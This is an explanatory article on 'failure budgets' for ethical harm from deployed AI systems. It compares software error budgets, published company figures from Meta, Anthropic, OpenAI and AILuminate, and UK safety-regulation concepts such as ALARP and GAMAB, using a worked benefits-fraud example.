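# Acceptable-failure budgets for ethical harms in deployed AI

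## What is a failure budget for ethical harm?

A failure budget for ethical harm is a limit on how often an AI system may cause a particular kind of harm, such as encouraging self-harm in a chatbot reply or flagging an honest benefit claimant for fraud. The operator, meaning the organisation that deploys the system and answers for it, sets the limit in advance and states what it must do if the system exceeds it. Until then, the operator carries on running the system.

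The idea comes from software engineering, where teams run websites on an "error budget" of tolerated failures. Its use for AI is recent, and definitions vary. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for judging deployed language models, uses "failure budget" to mean the tolerated probability of each kind of serious failure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) defines it as a maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests, with severe failures counting for more. Bajaj sets the budget by use, so the same model gets 1 per 1,000 when it helps decide on credit and 20 per 1,000 when it searches a company's internal documents.

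Both definitions centre on a rate, but a rate alone does not bind anyone. A complete budget has five parts: the failure class, which is the defined kind of harmful result that counts; the unit of exposure the operator counts failures against, such as messages, users, decisions or years; the ceiling; the time window over which the operator adds up the failures; and the consequence of exceeding the ceiling. A company that promises "less than 0.1% harmful responses" has given a ceiling and a unit, but no time window or consequence, so nobody can tell whether one bad week would break the promise or what would happen if it did.

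### The error budget in software

*Site Reliability Engineering* (Murphy, Beyer and colleagues, 2016) describes Google's method of keeping large services running. Its chapter on budgets, *Embracing Risk*, starts with a conflict between developers, who get credit for shipping new features, and reliability engineers, who get credit for keeping the service up. The two goals conflict because every new release may break something. Without an agreed number for how much failure is acceptable, the balance between them can depend on who negotiates better.

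The error budget replaces the haggling with a subtraction. Product managers set an objective, such as 99.9% uptime. The remaining 0.1% is the budget, which Google's *Availability Table* converts into 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A monitoring system that belongs to neither side measures the actual uptime. New releases continue until outages use up the budget, then stop while engineers work to make the service more reliable.

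A budget can count failed requests instead of minutes. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template for an imaginary mobile game, allows 1,000 errors per million requests over four weeks. The table compares the template's five parts with an invented budget for a benefits agency that uses software to look for fraud.

| Part | Thurgood's game service | A benefits agency (invented) |
|---|---|---|
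| Failure class | A request that fails | A fraud flag on an honest claim |
| Unit of exposure | Requests | Claims |
| Ceiling | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Time window | The preceding four weeks | The preceding four weeks |
| Consequence | No changes except security fixes and top-priority repairs | Caseworkers take over all flagging until the agency finds the cause |

A freeze on releases suits software because, by Thurgood's estimate, changes cause roughly 70% of outages. But a fraud model that wrongs honest people will keep wronging them during a freeze, so the agency has to stop using it in the decision.

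The original also transfers badly to ethical harm because Google's engineers want the budget spent. Google treats its reliability objective as a maximum as well as a minimum, because each further improvement can cost 100 times the last and a customer with an unreliable phone won't notice it. Google's *Service Level Objectives* describes how the company deliberately took an internal service called Chubby offline because it had been working better than promised and other teams had come to depend on that. A budget for ethical harm sets only an upper limit on harm, since no one would advise a lender to discriminate more because its budget allowed it.

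Google can also set the budget by comparing what an improvement costs with what it is worth. In its worked example, going from 99.9% to 99.99% availability is worth $900 to a service that earns $1 million, so an improvement that costs more is not worth making. This comparison works because the same firm pays for the improvement and bears the loss from failures. Abbas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued in error, but not to severe clinical errors or leaks of sensitive data. They give each of those its own ceiling, "a budget to respect, not a cost to trade". Google also describes a fault that no budget covers. If a contacts application shows one user's private contacts to another, the engineers should take the whole service down while they fix it, however rarely the fault occurs.

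Downtime is the wrong measure of failure for most AI systems, which tend to keep running while their outputs get worse. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how firms keep critical services going, therefore calls for tolerances that cover correctness as well as availability, and for each firm to define in advance "how bad is too bad".

### Metrics, targets and operating thresholds

Most of the numbers that organisations publish about their AI systems are metrics or targets rather than budgets. A metric is a measurement. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that responses that missed its standards fell by 65% to 80% across several areas of mental health. That figure describes a change but doesn't commit the company to anything. A target is a rate that the organisation hopes to reach. Google suggests telling a hope from a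 commitment by asking what happens if the organisation misses the number. Google's *Implementing SLOs* uses the term "aspirational" for an objective that a team tracks but that its policy exempts from any action.

The operating threshold, unlike the budget, is a setting inside the system. Suppose the benefits agency's software scores every claim from 0 to 100 and flags those above 80. In four weeks it scores 100,000 claims, of which 500 are fraudulent. It catches 400 frauds but also flags 1% of the honest claims, or 995 people. These are false positives, cases where the system acted when it should not have. The 100 frauds it missed are false negatives. A ceiling of 1 in 1,000 claims allows only 100 false positives, so the agency is far over budget. Raising the threshold to 95 might reduce false positives to 80, which is within budget, but the software might then miss 350 frauds.

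An operator can meet a budget for one kind of error by making more of the other. In fraud detection, the resulting harm may be mostly financial. In a system that looks for signs of suicidal intent or removes threats from a social network, false negatives may be worse than false positives and need their own limit. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated content moderation across languages, advises developers who reduce false positives for one community to treat the work as unfinished until they have measured how it affected that community's protection. Operators also cannot avoid the choice by declining to set a threshold. Abbas and colleagues point out that any system that acts on some cases and not others has a threshold somewhere, perhaps in a prompt or a business rule.

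The agency's software wrongly flags just 1% of honest claims, yet about 71% of the claims it flags (995 of 1,395) are honest, because the base rate of fraud (its share of all claims) is so low. OpenAI has the same problem when it searches conversations for signs of crisis, and it accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations.

How much any of these errors matters depends on its severity. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. A failure budget avoids the need for a formula by capping the probability of a single class of failures that are about equally severe. This only works if the class is narrow. "Harmful response", for example, would include both rudeness and lethal medical advice. Bajaj allows failures of different severity in one class and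 weights them, counting a critical failure as 3 and a low-severity one as 0.5, so six low-severity failures equal one critical failure. Treating them as equal is a moral judgement, and using these weights means accepting it without argument.

### Three kinds of ethical harm

Ethical harm covers a harmful output, a wrong decision about a person, and a pattern of inequality between groups. A budget for one of these can miss the others completely.

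Only some bad outputs are harmful. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) studied people who use language models regularly and found that they treated invented facts and misunderstandings as routine and put harm in a separate category. One participant had asked about sterile lab specimens, and the model recommended ethanol for live frogs, which would have killed them. Unlike an ordinary failure, which the user can fix with some rework, a harmful output has consequences that a second prompt cannot undo. The person at risk is usually whoever relies on the answer. Bajaj cites the Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling, under a policy that did not exist, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable.

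A wrong decision can harm someone who never used the system. From 1999, the UK Post Office's Horizon system produced false accounting shortfalls, and more than 700 sub-postmasters were then wrongfully prosecuted. Horizon was conventional accounting software, although Bajaj lists it among AI failures. It is relevant here because the institution treated its output as the truth about a person. Such harm is most naturally counted by decision or by person, and a single failure may last for years.

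Inequality between groups does not show up in any single case, and an average can hide it. Imagine a moderation tool that wrongly removes 0.5% of posts in the majority dialect and 5.5% of posts in a minority dialect. If nine posts in ten are in the majority dialect, the average is 1%. The tool meets a 1% ceiling even though minority speakers are eleven times as likely to have an innocent post taken down. Abbas and colleagues therefore require every ceiling to hold within each affected group. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* asks developers to publish error rates in both directions for each language variety, along with the gap between them. If the ceiling were 6% for every group, the tool would meet Abbas and colleagues' requirement and the elevenfold gap would remain. An operator that regards the gap itself as the wrong therefore needs a separate failure class for it.

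The EU's legal definition of a "serious incident" already covers more than physical injury. Under the European Commission's text, it includes death, serious harm to health, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights.

### Why the unit of exposure matters

A chatbot that does harm in 0.01% of conversations and holds 10 million conversations a month has 1,000 harmful ones each month. A person who has 200 conversations a year with it has about a 2% chance of at least one harmful conversation that year (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰). All three figures describe the same system, but an operator that wants to look safe will quote the 0.01%.

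The 2% figure also depends on everyone running the same risk. Suppose all the harm falls on the 1% of users who are in some sort of crisis, and they chat as often as everyone else. Their rate is then 1% per conversation, and their chance of at least one harmful exchange over 200 conversations is about 87%. Real harm is probably uneven in this way, though less extremely. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe type, a conversation that could lead the user into false beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Across the types studied, rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. The researchers measured the potential for harm and mostly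 could not observe whether harm followed.

Published figures also depend on the unit of measurement. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. These figures measure signs of distress in users, not failures by the model. The per-user figure would exceed a ceiling of 0.05%, while the per-message figure would fall below it. Converting between units can also hide assumptions. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the US aviation limit as less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one per 114,155 plane-years. The second figure is correct only if planes fly 24 hours a day, all year.

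The time window needs similar care. Google prefers a rolling four weeks to a calendar month because users do not forget a large outage on the 31st when a new month begins the next day. A thousand harmful conversations in one afternoon also use up as much of a monthly budget as a thousand spread evenly over the month, though the burst probably comes from a single fault that someone should have caught.

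### The case for stating a number

An operator that deploys a system that sometimes fails is tolerating some rate of failure, whether or not anyone has stated it. For language models, that rate is not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models with safety training. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that answers a million queries a day will average one harmful answer daily. Campos and colleagues argue that AI developers set their tolerance implicitly through the safeguards they choose to build, in a form most outsiders cannot read. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) makes the same complaint about a company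 that says risk science is too immature for it to state a tolerance. It argues that the company will operate with some tolerance regardless, so it may as well state its current one. Whether any rate of wrongs can be acceptable is also disputed, and Abbas and colleagues warn that writing the assumptions down does not make the harm acceptable. They argue for doing it anyway because outsiders can audit and challenge a number only if it is explicit.

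## What tolerances do companies already work to?

In 2022, people who assessed ethical risks inside AI companies often had no numerical tolerance to work to. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 of them at six companies, held between June and August of that year, before ChatGPT came out. The interviewees had no common definition of an ethical risk and no clear rules on which problems a team had to fix. Product teams fixed what suited their priorities and resources. One program manager described teams that were trying to act responsibly without guidance and struggled with the question "What's fair enough?" The manager also worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?"

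The researchers also showed the interviewees a method from reliability engineering, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis. A team lists the ways a product can fail, scores each out of ten for severity, likelihood and detection, and multiplies the three scores. Interviewees liked the structure, but the method only ranks failures against each other and doesn't set a limit on how much failure is acceptable. If detection scores are equal, a failure with severity 9 and likelihood 2 ranks the same as one with severity 3 and likelihood 6. Interviewees also doubted that they could supply the scores. One research scientist said you don't know if some serious concerns are "10% likely, 90% likely".

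Since then, several companies' numbers have become public, some through leaks. None of the best-documented ones is a complete failure budget for harm.

### Meta's limits on fighting scam ads

The most detailed numbers come from Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In November and December 2025, Reuters published figures from the company's internal documents (reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Meta estimated in December 2024 that its platforms showed users 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud. The OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025) lists the case as an AI incident because automated systems judge which advertisers to ban.

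| Figure in the documents | What it applies to | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 95% certainty of fraud | When Meta bans an advertiser | Operating threshold |
| 0.15% of revenue, first half of 2025 | Revenue that enforcement may cost | Cap on the cost of prevention |
| 7.3%, then 6%, then 5.8% of revenue | Income from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods | Target |
| 75% of valid reports | Users' scam reports that Meta dismisses | Target |
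| "Maintain the % of global harm" | Banned ads from China | Target |

Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected fraudsters below that threshold more in its ad auctions to make scams less profitable. If the scores are accurate and 1,000 advertisers each score 90%, about 900 of them are fraudsters, but all 1,000 stay on the platform because banning them would also remove about 100 honest businesses. If Meta could only ban advertisers or leave them alone, a 95% threshold would make sense for a company that considered one wrongful ban as bad as leaving 19 fraudsters on the platform (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19). The higher prices should prevent some of the harm, so the trade-off is less lopsided than that ratio suggests.

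The number of scams that get through depends on how many fraudsters score below 95%, so the threshold does not limit it. Meta also blocked small advertisers only after they had been flagged for financial fraud at least eight times, while some bigger spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

The 0.15% figure, which looks most like a budget, limits the cost of preventing harm rather than the harm itself. Over six months, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than that share of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. An operator that uses up a failure budget has to stop the system, whereas Meta's team would have had to stop enforcing once it used up its allowance. The allowance would have stayed at $135 million even if scams had doubled that spring.

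The $135 million limit was small compared with the size of the problem. In November 2024 Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with a higher legal risk. Even if the team had blocked nothing else, the limit would have covered only about 4% of those ads by value. In practice it would have covered less, because the manager in charge told staff that honest ads blocked by mistake also counted towards the limit.

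Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. But the manager had written "We have specific revenue guardrails", which suggests that staff treated it as a constraint, though perhaps one that executives could lift. Events a few months later also suggest this. In May 2025 staff found 800 Chinese ad accounts that had brought in $28 million in a month from rule-breaking ads. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the big agencies that controlled the accounts, and another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta said the numbers in that document were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.

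The falling percentages in the table come from a plan that executives presented to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, in October 2024. The executives estimated that scams, illegal gambling and banned goods brought in 10.1% of revenue in 2024, and aimed to reduce that to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Reuters describes no consequence for missing these figures, so they are targets. The planned fall in the last year is only 0.2 percentage points, which suggests that executives expected to tolerate a rate close to 6%.

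A share of revenue is also an odd way to measure harm. The share can fall while the amount of money stays the same. If Meta's total revenue grew by 74% between 2024 and 2027, 5.8% of its 2027 revenue would equal the 2024 sum. The share also measures what Meta earns rather than what victims lose, so charging suspected fraudsters more could raise it even as users saw fewer scams.

Stone called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", because it counted many legitimate ads, and declined to give a newer one. According to The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026), another Meta manager, Rima Amin, said at an advertising conference in early 2026 that real scams "might" have made up 3–4% of revenue in 2024, which is still $5 billion to $7 billion. The two estimates are hard to compare, since the higher one also covers gambling and banned goods. If Amin is right,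 though, Meta set its targets using a measure that overcounts, and outsiders cannot tell how reaching 6% would affect users.

The 75% figure concerned people who had asked Meta for help. In 2023 safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Staff hoped to cut that to 75% or less. Just meeting the target would have meant acting on 21,000 more valid reports a week and still dismissing 75,000. Staff seem to have based the target on how much they could improve on 96%, rather than on how many dismissals users should have to put up with.

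Meta came closest to declaring a rate of harm acceptable in its Chinese ad business. Its services are banned in China, but companies there can buy ads aimed at foreigners. Reuters reported, in a December story reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes, that about 19% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue in 2024 came from scams and other banned ads. A dedicated team cut this share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. By February 2025, managers had given up on bringing Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world and aimed only to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Because this target was a proportion, harm from China could grow as fast as harm from everywhere else. Meta had already reached 9%, so the 16% was not a technical limit.

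Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. He said Meta dropped the goal of parity to focus on the most serious harms.

Meta has since announced a public target for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 55% in 2024 and 70% in 2025. Its reason for not aiming for 100%, according to The Record, is that verification works best as part of a "multi-layered, risk-based approach". Meeting this target for a safeguard would not cap the harm, because the unverified 10% of revenue could still include nearly all the income that Meta's 2024 estimate attributed to scams and banned goods.

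Meta's internal numbers now also figure in lawsuits. Santa Clara County in California sued Meta in May 2026, partly over the limits on costly enforcement (The Next Web, *Santa Clara County sues Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*). Rhode Island followed in October, the first US state to do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). On December 3 the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads nor done enough to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It proposed safeguards such as advertiser verification and better reporting tools, but no maximum rate of scams. Meta "firmly" rejected the finding, according to an Associated Press report relayed by Bot Mutiny (*EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram*, 2026).

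### Safeguards that block harmless requests

Anthropic has leaned towards the opposite error. When it released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some risky topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average.

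That measured 5% includes requests that the safeguards were right to catch, so it is not a false positive rate. If misuse is rare, most of the triggers may still be false positives, as most of the benefits agency's fraud flags were.

In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The change shows how far an operator can move a threshold within two months of release, but we can't tell from the percentage how many harmless questions the safeguards still block.

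Anthropic again chose caution for the next version, Fable 5.1. Because the model was better at hacking, the company opted for "a wider safety margin", according to its *System Card* (2026), the September report on its tests of the model. It accepted that its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, would "continue to block some benign or borderline uses", although it reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. On its standard tests for harmful replies, user wellbeing and bias, Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with the earlier Claude Mythos 5 rather than with a limit, and calls the results mixed.

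Meta and Anthropic both have to decide how sure a system must be before it turns a customer away. They may differ because they fear different mistakes. A company that thinks one missed attack is as bad as 99 blocked harmless requests should block whenever the chance of misuse is above 1%. By the same arithmetic, Meta's threshold implies that wrongly turning a customer away is 19 times as bad as missing a case of misuse. Anthropic's summary describes its margin only in words, so readers cannot calculate the ratio.

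### OpenAI's figures on suicidal conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI published two numbers about ChatGPT's most dangerous conversations, though they don't give a failure rate for them. About 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. GPT-5, then the default model, behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91% of a set of test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version.

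The 0.15%, like OpenAI's figures on psychosis, is the share of users in distress, not of bad answers. The 91% comes from more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI selected because they were likely to draw bad answers. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic.

Multiplying these two percentages does not show how many people got a bad answer. Out of a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people, and 9% of 1,500 is 135. The true number may be lower, because the test cases are harder than most real conversations. It may also be higher, because someone in crisis can send many messages in a week, and one bad reply may be enough to do harm. To find the real rate, OpenAI would have to sample actual conversations of this kind and judge the replies.

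OpenAI reported a 65% drop in substandard replies about self-harm in real use, but it doesn't give the starting rate. A 65% drop could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first leaves ten times as many bad replies. OpenAI also doesn't say what rate it would consider acceptable. Any such rate would depend on who was judging, since the clinicians who graded replies on mental health, suicide and emotional reliance agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

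OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate test scores for 13 kinds of harmful content. For the October model, the share of replies without disallowed content ranged from 71% for threatening harassment to 98% for emotional reliance. The mental health score rose from 27% in August to 93% in October, but OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which partly explains the low starting score. The extremism score fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. OpenAI gives no pass mark for any category, so a reader cannot tell whether 71% is a failure or whether the drop in the extremism score mattered.

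### AILuminate's one in a thousand

AILuminate, a public benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, sets a numerical limit on harmful answers from chatbots. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. Testers send a chatbot prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, and a group of language models judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). The official test has 12,000 private prompts, according to MLCommons. A chatbot gets the top grade, Excellent, only if less than 0.1% of its answers violate the rules, which means fewer than 12.

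The other four grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference system:

| Grade | Violating answers compared with the reference |
|---|---|
| Very Good | No more than half as many |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times as many |
| Poor | At least 3 times as many |

MLCommons uses as its reference the second-best score among models with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. This guarantees that at least two widely available systems earn a Good or better. If the reference is 2%, a chatbot that breaks the rules in 2.5% of its answers gets a Good. If the reference later improves to 1%, the same chatbot drops to Fair, even if it still breaks the rules in 2.5% of its answers. Ghosh and colleagues expect the standard to rise this way. But if the open models got worse, other chatbots could also get worse and keep their grades.

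Ghosh and colleagues call 0.1% the "current ideal". To encourage progress, they chose a level that no tested system had reached. They based it on what developers might achieve rather than how much harm a one-in-a-thousand rate would do. The same 0.1% applies to each hazard separately, so the benchmark sets the same standard for defamation as for help with weapons of mass destruction, whereas a limit based on severity would differ between the two.

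Judging errors also affect the fixed threshold more than the relative grades. The judging models tend to flag too many answers as violations, because their designers' main concern was to avoid missing real ones. If the models wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe chatbot would score about 0.5% and miss the top grade. Much of this error cancels out in the relative grades, because it affects the reference system's score too, but the remaining uncertainty can still span several grades.

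MLCommons attaches no consequence to a bad AILuminate grade. A buyer could do so by refusing any chatbot graded below Very Good, and Ghosh and colleagues want the grades to help people decide what to buy or release. But that rule would limit only the rate of violations on hostile test prompts. The rate among the buyer's own customers could be much lower, or higher if some of them were expert attackers, whom the benchmark does not simulate.

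Version 1.0 also leaves out bias. MLCommons explains that each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark excludes hazards that need a longer context or repeated interactions. For example, a chatbot might advise women to ask for lower salaries than equally qualified men. Each answer might look reasonable, and the bias would appear only when someone compared many of them. The benchmark's hate category should catch a slur, but this chatbot could still earn an Excellent.

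## How do safety regulators decide that a risk is low enough?

British regulators have published limits on the risk of death at work since 1988, starting with nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on how much risk to workers and the public was tolerable. According to HSE, he thought that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and that the public had too little information to understand how nuclear regulation worked. Unlike the company figures in the previous section, HSE's approach combines an upper limit with a duty to keep reducing risk below it.

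### Three bands of risk

In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the nuclear guidelines to other workplace hazards. HSE sorts risks into three bands. If a risk is unacceptable, the activity must change or stop whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. People will live with a tolerable risk for benefits such as jobs or electricity, provided the operator keeps it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A broadly acceptable risk is about as small as the risks people ignore in daily life.

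The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses the same bands. The table gives HSE's general limits and the nuclear limits from ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), all as a chance per year.

| Risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a worker, any industry (HSE) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Death of a member of the public from work activities (HSE) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
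| Death of a person on or off a nuclear site from a radiation accident there (ONR) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| A radiation accident that kills 100 or more (ONR) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people applies to the total risk of such an accident. The other limits apply to the risk to an individual, so a high risk to a few people can breach them even when the average risk is low. ONR usually calculates the risk for a hypothetical person with the greatest exposure, such as someone who lives on the site boundary. A benefits agency could do the same for a claimant with irregular earnings, whose honest claims look the most like fraud.

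Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took its numbers largely from risks that people already put up with. It chose a one in a million risk of death per year because the average person has about a 1 in 100 chance of dying in any year, and electricity adds roughly one in a million to that. For an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people, HSE's limit is 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk from the local industrial plants just tolerable after improvements.

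The upper limits rarely make any difference. A worker at the limit of 1 in 1,000 a year would have about a 4% chance of dying on the job over a 40-year career. In British construction, the rate in 1999–2000 was 1 in 21,438, more than 20 times lower. Most of the pressure to improve therefore has to come from the ALARP duty.

The duty to reduce risk is law, and it applies in all three bands. The bands are ONR's policy for deciding where its inspectors spend their time. A nuclear operator within its limit must still make any reasonably practicable improvement, even when the risk is below one in a million, whereas an operator that keeps within a failure budget can carry on as it is.

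### What counts as reasonably practicable

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. As ONR quotes the judgment, the court said to weigh the risk against the "sacrifice, whether in money, time or trouble" needed to avert it. An employer can refuse a safety measure only by showing that the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. It therefore can't refuse a measure just because it costs £1.01 for every £1 of benefit, as it could under an ordinary cost-benefit test.

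The court also held that cost should count for less as the risk grows, in a passage that the pipeline operators' association quotes in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020). Regulators express this with a "disproportion factor". UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views, gives the rule as a formula. An operator can refuse a measure if:

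cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

At the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a disproportion factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Regulators still use these figures as starting points, but neither HSE nor ONR has a formula for when a disproportion becomes gross.

To use the rule, someone has to put a price on the benefit. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. This means that an average person would pay about £10 to cut their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people did so, they would spend £1 million and prevent one death on average. With a factor of 10, an operator would have to spend up to £10 million to prevent one expected death. HSE doubled the £1 million figure for deaths from cancer, because it believed people would pay more to avoid them.

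The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not consider whether an operator can afford a safety measure. Its test, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), compares the cost of a measure with the harm it prevents. Meta's limit on enforcement, 0.15% of revenue, would not be a defence under this test.

### Pricing a wrongful fraud flag

Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly flags 400 honest people a year for fraud. For £300,000 a year, staff could check each flag before the agency acts on it, which would cut the number to 100. The check would prevent 300 wrongful flags at £1,000 each. If V is the value of preventing one wrongful flag and the disproportion factor is 3, the agency can refuse the check only if:

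£300,000 > 3 × 300 × V, so V < £333

The answer depends heavily on the factor:

| Disproportion factor | The agency can refuse the check if it values a wrongful flag below |
|---|---|
| 1 | £1,000 |
| 2 | £500 |
| 3 | £333 |
| 10 | £100 |

ALARP therefore still requires an agency to put a price on the harm. An agency that applies a factor of 3 and refuses the check has implicitly valued preventing a wrongful flag at less than £333. It might be able to defend that value if a flag means a letter and a two-day delay, but £333 looks far too low if the flag stops money that a family needs for rent. The agency doesn't need an exact price. It only has to judge whether preventing a wrongful flag is worth more or less than £333.

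The agency also can't avoid putting a value on a wrongful flag by calling it beyond price, because V would then be infinite and the agency would have to pay for any check that prevented even one flag. Suppose a second check costs another £300,000 and cuts the number of wrongful flags from 100 to 50. That is £6,000 for each flag prevented, so with the same factor the agency can refuse the check if V is below £2,000. If the test requires the first check but not the second, V must be between £333 and £2,000.

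The agency must also count what a check saves. HSE subtracts direct savings from the cost of a measure, but not gains in reputation. If the first check saved the agency £60,000 of work on appeals, its net cost would be £240,000, and the agency could refuse it only if V was below £267.

None of this shows whether the residual risk, the remaining 100 wrongful flags, is tolerable. As HSE points out, a cost-benefit test sets no upper limit on risk, so a large enough benefit could justify any amount of harm. HSE therefore bases its upper limit on a different principle, that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Cost and benefit matter more below that limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that choosing between such criteria can reflect an ethical view that people rarely state.

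### At least as good as the old system

French railways have used a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "overall at least as good"), which doesn't require putting a price on risk. Under this rule, a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable one already in service.

GAMAB is an appealing rule for AI that takes over decisions from people. Suppose caseworkers wrongly flagged 500 honest people a year, and software reviewing the same claims now wrongly flags 400. The software passes, even without the £300,000 check that ALARP might require. If the caseworkers had wrongly flagged only 80, the software would fail even with the check, however much money the software saved. GAMAB is therefore stricter the better the old system was.

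Whether the software does better than caseworkers also depends on whether the agency counts errors per claim or total errors. Caseworkers might have had time to examine only 20,000 claims and wrongly flagged 1% of them, or 200 people. If the software examines 100,000 claims and wrongly flags 0.4%, or 400 people, it makes fewer mistakes per claim but wrongs twice as many people. If the agency never audited its caseworkers, it has no baseline for comparison.

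An overall total can also hide inequality, as the average did for the moderation tool in the first section. If the caseworkers' mistakes were spread evenly across all claimants but most of the software's mistakes fall on immigrants, the software could pass while wronging more immigrants than the caseworkers did. An agency could prevent this by requiring the software to do at least as well as the caseworkers for each group, which is stricter than the railway rule.

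GAMAB works better as a minimum than as a replacement for ALARP. HSE comes close to using it this way, since it wants standards "improved or at least maintained" and risks kept as low as reasonably practicable. But some AI systems, such as a chatbot that millions of people confide in, have no obvious predecessor to compare with.

### Criticisms of ALARP

Critics call ALARP vague because operators cannot know in advance where a disproportion becomes gross. In 2011 (a date from Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*), the UK's Supreme Court examined the test, and Lord Mance called the phrase "gross disproportion" "an unjustified gloss" on the law. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a review for the British government, found that people still disagreed about whether his comment was binding, and recommended a test of plain proportionality instead. If that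 meant a factor of 1, the benefits agency could refuse its check whenever it valued a wrongful flag below £1,000.

Regulators reply that operators seldom need to do the calculation. HSE expects them to start with established good practice, such as a guard on a dangerous machine, and says this is enough in most cases. This argument is weaker for AI because good practice is still forming. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little stable scientific consensus about the most advanced systems and warns that some emerging safety practices may undermine established risk management.

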